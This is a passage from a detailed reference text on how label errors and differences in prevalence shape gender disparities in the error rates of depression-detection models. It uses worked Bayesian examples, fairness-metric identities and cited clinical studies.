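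The annotators agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.85 for one pair and 0.95 for the other. *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* (Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2018) also reports 0.95 for its 1,610 summaries, of which 460 were positive. *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making* reports disagreement in about 10 per cent of cases in a subset where each summary had three labels on average. High agreement shows that the rule was clear, not that the patients were depressed, because two careful readers will both mark the citalopram note as positive.

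The labels also depend on the type of document. Annotators found depression in 24.2 per cent of the discharge summaries but only 5.4 per cent of the nursing notes. The gap is too large to come from differences between the patients. A typical discharge summary is about seven times as long as a nursing note and is more likely to list past diagnoses and current drugs. If doctors write more about mood in women's notes than in men's, women will have more positive labels for the same illness.

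When a dataset labels people as depressed based on antidepressant prescriptions, its labels reflect gender differences in prescribing. Thunander Sundbom, Bingefors and colleagues (2017), in *Are men under-treated and women over-treated with antidepressants?*, compared questionnaire answers with the Swedish prescription register. Slightly more men than women reported depression (12.3 against 11.2 per cent), but 9.8 per cent of women and 5.3 per cent of men had an antidepressant prescription. If an annotator labelled these people by prescription alone, depression would look 1.8 times as common in women as in men.

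Of those with prescriptions, about two thirds of the men and nearly three quarters of the women did not report depression. As in the older Swedish cohort, the drug may have relieved their depression or been prescribed for another condition. Another 10.5 per cent of men and 8.6 per cent of women reported depression but had no prescription, so the prescription rule would miss them.

Doctors' choices after a diagnosis seem to add little to the gender gap in antidepressant prescriptions. *The influence of general practitioner and patient sex* found that in Catalan primary care, the odds of receiving an antidepressant at the time of diagnosis were 11 per cent higher for women with a male doctor and 13 per cent higher for women with a female doctor. Jacob and Kostev (2016), in *Gender-based differences in the antidepressant treatment of patients with depression*, followed 89,962 newly diagnosed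 patients of German psychiatrists and found no significant difference in treatment between men and women within three years. Among those with mild depression, for example, 77.3 per cent of men and 78.5 per cent of women started treatment. Most of the gap must therefore come from who gets diagnosed and from antidepressants prescribed for other conditions.

The guide labels intentional overdose as depression, accidental overdose as substance abuse, and heavy drinking as alcohol abuse. A man whose depression shows mainly as drinking would get the alcohol label but, without a recorded diagnosis or prescription, no depression label. His notes could then be used as examples of a patient without depression.

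Researchers who reuse annotators' marks have to settle disagreements and choose the negative examples. Sogancioglu's group did this differently in its two studies. In the clinician study, Sogancioglu and colleagues treated a note as positive if at least one annotator had marked depression. They dropped negative notes with any other psychiatric disorder, but kept notes marked only for alcohol abuse as negatives. In the phenotyping study, they used a majority vote, with ties counting as positive, and accepted as negatives only notes without any of the 13 conditions.

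| | Women's notes positive | Men's notes positive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any annotator | 119 of 303 (39%) | 134 of 412 (33%) | 1.21 |
| Majority vote, all notes | 110 of 239 (46%) | 121 of 332 (36%) | 1.26 |
| Majority vote, training set | 90 of 180 (50%) | 90 of 180 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Majority vote, test set | 20 of 59 (34%) | 31 of 152 (20%) | 1.66 |

The clinician study reports a total of 180 positive notes, but its rows add up to 253. The voting rule hardly changes the ratio of women's to men's positive rates, but the split into training and test sets changes it a great deal. The researchers put equal numbers of women's and men's positive and negative notes into the training set so that the model would not learn to favour a class or a gender. The leftover notes formed the test set, where women's notes are 1.66 times as likely as men's to be labelled positive. Because this ratio is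 a by-product of the balancing, it can't be used to estimate the gender difference among Boston's patients.

### Self-disclosure on social media

People who announce a diagnosis online must first have received one, so this label reflects gender differences in help-seeking and diagnosis, as well as in willingness to tell strangers. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) examines two Twitter datasets built this way. The compilers searched for phrases such as "I have been diagnosed with", and reviewers then checked that each statement looked genuine. One dataset has 475 users who disclosed depression and the other has 1,400, each with an equal number of controls.

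Women are over-represented among these users even after allowing for their higher rate of depression. Aguirre and colleagues assumed that women and men use Twitter equally and that depression is nearly 1.9 times as common in women, which implies that about 65 per cent of depressed users are women. The share was higher in both datasets. The excess may come from gender differences in diagnosis or disclosure, or from errors in the gender labels, which the researchers inferred from the text of the tweets using a classifier that was about 83 per cent accurate.

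The compilers matched the controls in the smaller dataset to the depressed users by inferred age and gender. This removes the gender gap in prevalence from the data, because about half of the women and half of the men are labelled depressed. The controls are random users who never mentioned a diagnosis. Aguirre and colleagues cite an estimate that 8.1 per cent of American adults are depressed. At that rate, about 38 of the 475 controls would be depressed people labelled as healthy. Since depression is more common in women, the "healthy" label would be wrong more often for women than for men.

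### How label error changes the gender ratio

The formula for recorded diagnoses in the previous section works for any of these labels. In terms of sensitivity and specificity, it is

labelled rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

Sensitivity and specificity here measure the accuracy of the label, not the model, and both can differ by gender. The example uses data from the Swedish cohort of Bacigalupe and colleagues, with the research diagnosis as the truth and the hospital register as the label, although some people in the register had probably been depressed and recovered before the interview.

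Based on the counts given earlier, prevalence was 4.5 per cent for men and 5.2 per cent for women. The register's sensitivity was 34.7 per cent for men (17 of 49) and 43.8 per cent for women (42 of 96). Its false positive rate was 4.6 per cent for men (48 of 1,042) and 7.8 per cent for women (137 of 1,754).

Men: 0.045 × 0.347 + 0.955 × 0.046 = 0.060

Women: 0.052 × 0.438 + 0.948 × 0.078 = 0.097

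The prevalence ratio is 1.16, and the ratio in the labels is 1.62.

Nearly all of the increase comes from the register's lower specificity for women. If the register had been as accurate for women as for men, the labelled ratio would have been 1.04. This is below the true ratio because equal false positive rates reduce the relative difference between the genders. With women's actual false positive rate but men's sensitivity, the ratio would be 1.55. About 95 per cent of people are not depressed, so a false positive rate 3 percentage points higher adds about 3 points to the labelled rate, while a sensitivity 9 points higher adds only half a point.

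### A perfect score on the wrong label

Suppose one model copies the register exactly and another matches the research diagnosis exactly. An evaluator who has only the register would compute the rates in the first and third rows below.

| Model | Scored against | True positive rate, men / women | False positive rate, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the register | register | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
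| Copies the register | research diagnosis | 34.7% / 43.8% | 4.6% / 7.8% |
| Matches the research diagnosis | register | 26.2% / 23.5% | 3.1% / 3.2% |
| Matches the research diagnosis | research diagnosis | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

The copying model appears to satisfy equalised odds perfectly, but it wrongly flags 7.8 per cent of women and 4.6 per cent of men who are not depressed. The model that classifies everyone correctly appears to miss about three quarters of cases, and to miss slightly more women than men. Training it further to close that gap would make it less accurate.

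Medical imaging researchers call this the "biased ruler" effect. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes experiments with deliberately corrupted labels on programs that outline objects in pictures. When the researchers raised the corruption from 50 to 75 per cent in a set of face photographs, the measured gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the real gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) compares lower-quality labels with expert ones for younger and older patients, and reports that training on the biased labels amplified the bias.

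The UK Biobank study is closer to the case of depression because it uses real health records and real label errors. Jeong and colleagues used models to choose which undiagnosed people to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29 per cent fewer people with abnormal results than models trained on the blood tests. Among the anaemia models, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at detecting anaemia already present, so an evaluator who relied on later diagnoses would have chosen it.

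If one gender's labels contain errors, how much accuracy the model loses for that gender depends partly on how easily it can tell women and men apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment that relabelled 25 per cent of one group's positive cases as negative. The affected group lost more accuracy when the two groups were easy to distinguish. When they were hard to distinguish, the model learned the right pattern from the other group's labels, and accuracy for the affected group mostly recovered.

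Gender is easy to detect in hospital notes. In their phenotyping study, Sogancioglu and colleagues trained classifiers that identified patients' gender from embeddings of MIMIC-III notes with an average recall of 91 to 98 per cent. Missed diagnoses in men would therefore tend to make a model miss depressed men in particular. Replacing the gender words in the notes brought recall below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The replacement might also help a model apply what it learns from women's more complete labels to men, though the researchers did not test this.

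Label errors can also affect a model through the choice of threshold. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of mammograms, found that setting a model's threshold using biased labels could substantially harm one group or all of them. The researchers mislabelled 30 per cent of one class in the affected group.

### Auditing with imperfect labels

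The most direct remedy is to get better labels for a sample of the people in the test. Clinicians could interview them without seeing the model's output, and someone who didn't know the participants' gender could make the diagnosis, as in the Swedish study. The evaluator could then estimate the error rates of the model and the original labels separately for women and men.

Random sampling requires many interviews. If 4.5 per cent of men are depressed, interviewing 500 men at random would find about 22 who are, and an estimated sensitivity of 35 per cent would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. One solution is to interview everyone with a positive label or a positive model prediction, plus a random sample of the rest, and then weight the results to match the whole population.

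Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, offer another way to audit a model with few trusted labels. They start from a small random sample with trusted labels and a much larger set without them. Within each gender, they fit a model that predicts the true label from the audited model's score and other information, such as clinical variables. They use the fitted model to fill in the missing labels and calculate the error rates from the filled-in values. If the fitted model includes an intercept and the audited model's score and flag, the estimates converge to the true error rates even when the fitted model's form is wrong.

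In two audits, of health records and of medical images, this cut the variance by about half, which has about the same effect as doubling the number of labels. That saves a lot of time when a single discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes to label. But the method assumes a simple random sample, so it doesn't directly apply to designs that over-sample flagged people. It also assumes the small set of labels is correct. If annotators produced them with the MIMIC-III rule, the audit would give a precise estimate of how well the model detects antidepressant prescriptions, among other things.

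Having several people label each case reduces random mistakes but not the errors that a shared rule produces. Reporting agreement separately for women's and men's notes would help more, but Moseley and colleagues report it only by condition. Annotators could also record diagnosis, prescription and self-harm separately. The MIMIC-III dataset has a single yes-or-no column for depression, so researchers cannot use it to check how much of the gender gap comes from prescriptions alone.

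When better labels are unavailable, an evaluator can still calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to change the conclusion. In the invented clinic at the start, the model flagged 72 of 100 depressed men and 144 of 200 depressed women, so it passed the equal opportunity test. Suppose 20 of the 900 men labelled as not depressed were actually depressed. If the model had flagged none of them, its true positive rate for men would be 72 of 120, or 60 per cent. If it had flagged all of them, the rate would be 92 of 120, or 77 per cent. Errors in about 2 per cent of the men's "not depressed" labels could therefore change equal rates into a gap of 12 points against men or 5 points in their favour.

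The same approach works for the gender ratio. Rearranging the formula gives

prevalence = (labelled rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate),

where both accuracy terms are again the label's. Take the Swedish register's rates of 6.0 per cent for men and 9.7 per cent for women, and assume a sensitivity of 40 per cent for both. If the false positive rate is 2 per cent in both genders, the implied prevalence ratio is 1.9. If it is 5 per cent, the ratio is 4.9. The research diagnosis gave 1.16. When a condition is rare, small and uncertain differences in specificity swamp the answer, so an analysis of this kind should report a range of results and not a single corrected figure.

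Some researchers try to correct the model itself. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) proposes a method that estimates what each person's chance of a diagnosis would be if their group had the same diagnosis rate as a reference group. In simulations, an uncorrected model predicted too few cases in the under-diagnosed group, with 1.34 observed cases for every predicted case. The correction reduced this ratio to 1.02.

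Corrections like these rest on simplifying assumptions, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes of label-bias methods in general. For depression, the hardest choice is which group to use as the reference. If doctors miss depressed men, adjusting men's diagnosis rate to match women's would improve the predictions. But if doctors also diagnose depression in women who don't have it, as the Swedish data may suggest, the same adjustment would extend that error to men.

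## How a difference in prevalence becomes a difference in errors

A model can make different errors on women and men even if every label is right. If depression is more common in women, the same evidence should produce a higher estimate of risk for a woman than for a man. A model that accounts for this will flag a larger share of women than of men, among both the ill and the healthy. Ignoring the difference can equalize the error rates, but the risk estimates will then be too low for women and too high for men.

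### Prior odds and the strength of evidence

Let D mean that a person is depressed, G the person's gender, and E some evidence, such as a sentence in a note or a model's score. Bayes' rule gives the probability of depression once the evidence is in:

P(D | E, G) = P(E | D, G) × P(D | G) / P(E | G)

The probability of not being depressed has the same denominator. Dividing one by the other removes it and leaves the odds:

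P(D | E, G) / P(not D | E, G) = [P(D | G) / P(not D | G)] × [P(E | D, G) / P(E | not D, G)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, which depend only on how common depression is in that gender. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more often it appears in depressed people than in non-depressed people of the same gender.

With the US survey rates that Brody and Hughes report, the prior odds of depression are 0.190 for females and 0.112 for males. If the evidence is equally strong for a woman and a man, her posterior odds are always 1.70 times his. The difference in probability depends on how strong the evidence is.

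| Strength of the evidence | Woman's risk (%) | Man's risk (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (points away from depression) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 (no information) | 16.0 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 95.0 | 91.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 0.4 |

Gender affects the estimated probability of depression a lot when the other evidence is weak or moderate. The effect in percentage points is largest when that evidence brings the estimate near 50 per cent. If a discharge summary records a "history of major depression", the likelihood ratio is probably in the hundreds or thousands, and gender hardly changes the estimate.

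Gender can also change the strength of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 per cent of depressed women and 10 per cent of other women mention crying, compared with 23 per cent of depressed men and 3 per cent of other men. The strength of this evidence, the ratio of the two rates, is then 5 for women and 7.7 for men. A woman who mentions crying has a 49 per cent risk of depression, and a man who does has a 46 per cent risk. The risks are similar because the stronger evidence in men nearly offsets their lower prior odds.

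Other evidence about a person may already contain much of the information that gender would add. The predictD tool estimates a primary care patient's risk of a new depressive episode from ten predictors, including sex, age, past depression and current mental health. *External validation of the international risk prediction algorithm for major depressive episode* (Nigatu, Liu and Wang, 2016) lists its weights. Being male subtracts 0.212 from the log odds, so a woman's odds are 1.24 times those of a man whose other answers are the same. A difference of four points on a 100-point mental health scale has the same effect.

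### One risk threshold for everybody

Suppose a model gives each person a score. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 among healthy people and 1.5 among depressed people. These curves are the same for women and men, who differ only in prevalence, which is 16.0 per cent among women and 10.1 per cent among men. The model uses each person's score and gender to estimate their risk of depression, and flags anyone whose risk is at least 50 per cent.

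For two such curves, the strength of a score x is exp(1.5x − 1.125). A risk of 50 per cent means odds of 1, so a score gives that risk when its strength equals 1 divided by the prior odds.

Women: 1/0.190 = 5.25, so 1.5x − 1.125 = ln 5.25 = 1.658, and x = 1.86.

Men: 1/0.112 = 8.90, so 1.5x − 1.125 = ln 8.90 = 2.186, and x = 2.21.

A man therefore needs a higher score than a woman. The true positive rate is the share of the depressed curve above the cut-off, and the false positive rate is the share of the healthy curve above it. With Φ for the area of a standard bell curve to the left of a value:

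For women, the true positive rate is 1 − Φ(1.86 − 1.5) = 36 per cent, and the false positive rate is 1 − Φ(1.86) = 3.2 per cent.

For men, the true positive rate is 1 − Φ(2.21 − 1.5) = 24 per cent, and the false positive rate is 1 − Φ(2.21) = 1.4 per cent.

The model fails equalised odds by a wide margin even though the labels are correct, the risk estimates are exactly right, and the score works equally well in both genders.

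It also fails a gender-swap test. Anyone with a score between 1.86 and 2.21 would be flagged if female but not if male. That range holds 3.5 per cent of the women and 2.9 per cent of the men, so the mismatch ratio in a sample of 1,000 women and 1,000 men is 3.2 per cent.

With a gap of 1.5 standard deviations, a randomly chosen depressed person outscores a randomly chosen healthy one 86 per cent of the time, a figure called the C statistic or AUC. That is a little optimistic for a model without access to a diagnosis. *Preventing the onset of major depression*, the protocol of a Spanish trial, reports 0.82 for the Spanish version of predictD. Nigatu and colleagues found only 0.71 for the international version in US data. However, both tools predict future episodes, which is harder than detecting present ones.

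When the evidence is weaker, the relative difference between the model's detection rates for depressed women and depressed men is larger. If the average scores of depressed and non-depressed people are 1 standard deviation apart, the model detects 12 per cent of depressed women and 5 per cent of depressed men. If they are 3 standard deviations apart, it detects 83 per cent of depressed women and 78 per cent of depressed men.

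### One score cut-off, or equal flag rates

If the model doesn't know the gender, and can't infer it, it has to use the average prevalence. In a population that is half women, that is 13.05 per cent, and the 50 per cent threshold falls at a score of 2.01. Rounding to 2.0, the error rates are the same for everybody: a true positive rate of 1 − Φ(0.5) = 30.9 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 − Φ(2.0) = 2.3 per cent. The positive predictive values now differ:

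Women: 0.160 × 0.309 / (0.160 × 0.309 + 0.840 × 0.0228) = 72 per cent.

Men: 0.101 × 0.309 / (0.101 × 0.309 + 0.899 × 0.0228) = 60 per cent.

Demographic parity requires equal flag rates. Flagging about 6 per cent of each gender keeps the total number of flags the same, but the cut-off has to rise to 2.08 for women and fall to 1.90 for men.

| Women / men | Same risk threshold | Same score cut-off | Same flag rate |
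|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off score | 1.86 / 2.21 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.08 / 1.90 |
| Risk at the cut-off (%) | 50 / 50 | 55 / 42 | 58 / 39 |
| True positive rate (%) | 36 / 24 | 31 / 31 | 28 / 34 |
| False positive rate (%) | 3.2 / 1.4 | 2.3 / 2.3 | 1.9 / 2.9 |
| Positive predictive value (%) | 68 / 66 | 72 / 60 | 74 / 57 |
| Share flagged (%) | 8.4 / 3.6 | 6.8 / 5.2 | 6.1 / 6.1 |
| Wrong answers among 1,000 women and 1,000 men | 218 | 220 | 223 |

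Demographic parity is hard to defend here because the model would flag a man with a 40 per cent risk and pass over a woman with a 55 per cent risk, and it would find a smaller share of depressed women than of depressed men.

Most surprisingly, the bottom row shows that using gender prevents only about two errors in 2,000 people. The choice of rule barely changes the number of errors, but it greatly changes who is misclassified.

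With a single risk threshold, the model flags 2.3 times as many women as men, although depression is only 1.6 times as common in women. Few people reach a risk of 50 per cent, and a modest difference in prevalence becomes a larger ratio among them, much as it did with strict cut-offs in the earlier bell-curve example. An evaluator who expects the two ratios to match would wrongly conclude that this model is biased towards women.

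The same effect could explain some alarming results. DAIC-WOZ, a widely used collection of recorded interviews, includes 85 women, 23 of them depressed, and 101 men, 19 of them depressed, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025). For a detector trained on the audio, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) reports a disparate impact (usually the ratio of the two genders' flag rates) of 2.6 and attributes it to the model's reliance on gender.

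If 27 per cent of women and 19 per cent of men are depressed, as in DAIC-WOZ, and the score gap is 1 standard deviation, a perfectly calibrated model would flag women 2.6 times as often as men. The match with the real detector's ratio is partly luck, since that detector's threshold and score curves are unknown. A ratio of that size doesn't prove that a weak detector exaggerates the difference in prevalence.

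### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova worked out how the error rates depend on prevalence in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If p is the prevalence in a group, a share p × TPR of the group is depressed and flagged, and a share (1 − p) × FPR is healthy and flagged. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the first share divided by the sum of the two. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is therefore

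(1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR),

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same true positive rate and positive predictive value, the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of their prior odds, which is 1.70 in the US data. In the invented clinic at the start of this reference, both measures were the same for women and men, but the prior odds were 0.25 for women and 0.11 for men, so the false positive rates were 9 and 4 per cent.

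Equal opportunity and equal PPV can therefore hold together, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out, but only if the false positive rates differ. In the worked example, the 2.0 cut-off gives women a sensitivity of 31 per cent and a PPV of 72 per cent. Matching both in men would require a false positive rate of 1.3 per cent. No cut-off on the men's scores gives that rate together with 31 per cent sensitivity, because the score would have to separate depressed from healthy men by 1.71 standard deviations instead of 1.5.

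Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The program's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both were correct. In the data, 51 per cent of Black and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so an instrument with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates.

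Calibration is stricter than equal PPV, because it covers every level of risk. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it conflicts with a version of equalised odds that uses average scores. Let a be the average risk that the model gives to depressed people in a group and b the average it gives to healthy people. If the model is calibrated, the average risk over the whole group equals the prevalence:

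p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, so p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a).

Treating depressed people equally requires the same a for women and men, and treating healthy people equally requires the same b. The right-hand side would then be the same for both genders, but the left-hand side is 0.190 for women and 0.112 for men. Both requirements can be met only if a = 1 and b = 0, meaning the model gives every depressed person a risk of 100 per cent and every healthy person a risk of zero.

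Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal prevalences or nearly perfect prediction. Among Americans aged 20 to 39, where the survey's gender gap was smallest, the 2.0 cut-off would give a positive predictive value of 76 per cent for women and 69 per cent for men. Among teenagers, it would give 83 per cent for girls and 65 per cent for boys. A single test result for all ages would hide this difference between age groups.

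A calibrated model can still be unfair or even useless. A model that gave every woman a risk of 16.0 per cent and every man 10.1 per cent would be perfectly calibrated by gender, but at a threshold of 12 per cent it would flag all the women and none of the men. Similarly, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a lender judging applicants only by neighbourhood can have calibrated risk scores and still turn away creditworthy people in poor areas.

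Studies differ in which of the measures they use. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) concentrates on calibration. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical models, reports all the measures and leaves the hospital to decide which violations it can accept. The hospital still needs to know which violations to expect from a sound model.

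### What happens when the score works differently in women and men

The worked example assumed that depressed women and depressed men have the same scores. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call this case "label shift", in which prevalence differs between groups but the condition looks the same. It is the only case they analysed in which a model that ignores the group has equal error rates. In "presentation shift", prevalence is the same but the condition looks different, as the theory of male-type depression claims.

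If a model has a lower true positive rate for men than for women but the same false positive rate, this is a sign that it recognises depression less well in men. Suppose a model looks for sadness and crying, and depressed men average 1.0 on its score while depressed women average 1.5. Healthy men and women have the same scores. With a cut-off of 2.0 for everybody, the true positive rate is 31 per cent for women and 16 per cent for men, but the false positive rate is 2.3 per cent for both. A model that uses the difference in prevalence, by contrast, has higher true and false positive rates for women.

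Depression probably involves both kinds of shift, and the score may separate depressed from healthy people better in men. *Health-Related Internet Usage and Design Feature Preference for E-Mental Health Programs* describes separate risk models for Canadian men and women, with C statistics of 0.80 for men and 0.77 for women. In *Predictive performance of self-perceived health for depressive symptom development*, a study of older Europeans, most models also did slightly better in men, but the researchers did not test the differences for significance.

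Small differences of this kind can have a large effect on true positive rates. If the gap between depressed and healthy people is 1.6 standard deviations in men and 1.4 in women, a threshold of 50 per cent risk gives true positive rates of 29 per cent for men and 31 per cent for women, so the difference shrinks from 12 points to 2. The false positive rates remain far apart, at 1.5 per cent for men and 3.0 per cent for women. The prediction that healthy women get more false alarms is therefore safer than the prediction that depressed women get more correct flags.

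In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict depression from answers about people's health, background and habits in four datasets. In three of them, depression was more common in women, and the true positive rate was higher in women by 41 percentage points (young Americans, many at risk of maltreatment), 17 points (the US health survey) and 11 points (UK Biobank). In the fourth, a group of French students, depression was equally common in both sexes, and the true positive rates did not differ significantly.

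Sex was the most important predictor for the young Americans, whose model had at most 23 variables. It ranked much lower in the two larger datasets, which had 86 and up to 143 variables. This pattern fits Bayes' rule, since gender should matter less when a model has more other evidence. But the datasets also differed in size, participants' age and how researchers measured depression, so four comparisons can't show that prevalence caused the gaps.

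Dang and colleagues also say that a single threshold gives men a lower true positive rate and a higher false positive rate. The higher false positive rate doesn't fit their explanation that the model gives men lower probabilities, which should reduce both rates.

### What to expect from different kinds of data

The table gives the direction an evaluator should expect if the model separates depressed from healthy people equally well in both genders.

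| Data | Expected difference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model can tell gender, labels are sound | Women have higher true and false positive rates; positive predictive values are close | Women reach the risk threshold with weaker evidence |
| Text states the diagnosis | Almost none | The evidence swamps the prior odds |
| Labels come from clinical diagnosis | A stronger lean towards women than illness justifies, if doctors miss depressed men or over-diagnose women | The model learns the recorded gap |
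| Labels count male-type symptoms | A smaller lean towards women, or a lean towards men | The labels narrow or reverse the gap |
| Equal share of women and men depressed in the training data | Equal error rates; risk estimates too high, especially for men | The model has no gender gap to learn |
| Most depressed records are men's | A lean towards women if a larger share of women's records are positive, otherwise towards men | The share matters, not the count |

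A model may be able to tell a patient's gender even without a gender field in the data. Pfohl and colleagues show that if the other inputs reveal the group almost perfectly, a model that isn't given the group behaves like one that is. A classifier can identify a patient's gender from hospital notes with high accuracy, as described earlier, so deleting the "Sex: F" line changes little. Dang and colleagues found that removing sex from their data only partly closed the gaps between women and men.

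Where labels come from diagnoses, a model's scores may be perfectly calibrated against the hospital's records and still overstate women's risk and understate men's.

On Martin and colleagues' scale of eight male-type symptoms, more men than women counted as depressed. A model trained on these labels that knew a person's gender would therefore need slightly stronger evidence to flag a woman. But if the text it reads contains little about anger or drinking, it will miss many of the men whom the labels count as depressed. The higher prior odds for men may not make up for the weaker evidence.

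Researchers often balance their training data by selecting equal numbers of depressed and healthy people of each gender. For one set of experiments, Junias and colleagues cut DAIC-WOZ down to 19 people in each of the four groups. A model trained on such a sample learns prior odds of 1 for everybody, so a predicted risk of 50 per cent corresponds to evidence with a strength of 1, which favours neither depression nor health. In the US population, the actual risk at that score would be 16.0 per cent for a woman and 10.1 per cent for a man.

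The model can still rank people well within each gender. To correct its risk estimates for use outside the study, an evaluator can multiply its odds by 0.190 for women and 0.112 for men, or by the prior odds in the local clinic. The error rates for women and men will then differ again at any given risk threshold, so equal error rates on a balanced test set are weak evidence of how the model will perform in a clinic.

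In the clinician study by Sogancioglu and colleagues, men had more notes marked for depression than women did. But men also had many more notes without depression, so the odds of a positive label were higher for women (0.65) than for men (0.48). A model that uses gender should therefore lean towards flagging women. A model may also recognise depression less accurately in women, because it has fewer of their notes to learn from.

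Pfohl and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a difference in error rates comes only from a difference in risk. The evaluator re-weights the whole population so that its risk scores have the same distribution as the women's, then compares the model's performance on this population with its performance on women. If the difference disappears, the distribution of risk explains it. The check is only as reliable as the labels, and a poor model can pass it, such as the one that gives every woman 16.0 per cent and every man 10.1 per cent.

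### Whether a model should use gender

The argument for including gender in a model is that people with the same risk should get the same treatment, and a model that ignores gender treats them differently. In the worked example, when such a model reports a risk of 50 per cent, the true risk is 56 per cent for a woman and 43 per cent for a man. As a result, it fails to flag some women while flagging men with a lower risk.

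Corbett-Davies and Goel make this argument about COMPAS, which did not take gender into account in the Florida data they used. Women with a score of 7 out of 10 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60 per cent of the time. Judges who relied on the scores would have detained women with a lower risk than some of the men they released. Some judges mentally reduced the scores for women, which suggests that gender can still affect decisions when a model leaves it out.

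Doctors already use such information. Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* that 84 of the 821 tools on MDCalc, a popular website of medical calculators, use sex or gender as an input. In the interviews by Sogancioglu and colleagues, four of the five clinicians asked about depression did not think it unfair for a model to use gender, but they said they would not use it themselves to identify depression in a patient's notes.

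The usual objection to including gender is that it stereotypes patients, since a man gets a lower estimate because of what is true of other men. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes the same dispute about race. Critics object to judging patients by group averages, and developers worry that leaving race out makes predictions worse, especially for minorities. Every risk estimate relies on group averages, including estimates based on age, income and past illness, but this only partly answers the objection. Past depression is a fact about the patient's own mental health, while gender indicates only how often other people of that gender are ill.

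The model flags a man only when the strength of the evidence reaches 8.9, compared with 5.25 for a woman. It misses 76 per cent of depressed men and 64 per cent of depressed women, so men who already avoid doctors also get less help from the model. Dang and colleagues, whose clinicians considered a missed case worse than a false alarm, propose a separate threshold for the group with more misses. In the worked example, giving men the women's cut-off of 1.86 would find 12 more depressed men per 1,000 men but add 16 false alarms.

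A better answer is to lower the threshold for everybody. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the best threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. If correct answers have no cost or benefit, it is

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case).

A threshold of 50 per cent therefore implies that the two errors are equally bad. If missing a depressed person is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 20 per cent. The model would then find 72 per cent of depressed women and 59 per cent of depressed men, compared with 36 per cent of depressed men if the women's original cut-off were used for them. It would also wrongly flag 18 per cent of non-depressed women and 10 per cent of non-depressed men. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a short conversation with a doctor, but not if it leads directly to a prescription.

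**Over-medicalised women.** Per 1,000 people of each gender, the model with a 50 per cent threshold wrongly flags 27 women and 12 men. A flag is about equally reliable for both, since 68 per cent of flagged women and 66 per cent of flagged men are depressed. This would reassure a doctor, who sees only flagged people, but not a healthy woman, who is more than twice as likely as a healthy man to get a false alarm.

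The objection to using gender becomes much stronger if the prevalence figures are wrong, because all the arguments for using it assume that the difference is real. If doctors diagnose depression too readily in women, a model trained on their diagnoses will overestimate depression in women. Its flags will lead to more diagnoses in women, and the next model will learn from those.

Using gender may also make predictions less accurate for some groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, added sex and age group to a model that screens for sleep apnoea. The overall error fell from 20.4 to 19.4 per cent, but it rose from 19.3 to 21.9 per cent for women over 60 and from 23.9 to 26.7 per cent for men under 30. They propose that a model should use such information only if it makes predictions more accurate for every group, and if no group would get more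 accurate predictions by being treated as another group. Checking this requires training just one extra model.

Models that predict depression risk a similar error because the gender gap in depression changes with age. A model with one fixed adjustment for women would underestimate the gap for teenagers and overestimate it for young adults. The Spanish version of predictD avoids this by letting the effect of sex vary with age.

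The data on gender are often poor as well. Deb and colleagues found that 16 of the 84 tools mixed up sex and gender in their labels, and none offered more than two categories. A model that relies on these labels may give a transgender patient the wrong prior odds, and a non-binary patient has no correct category.

The case for using gender is weakest in a phenotype classifier, because the patient's gender can't change what the record contains.

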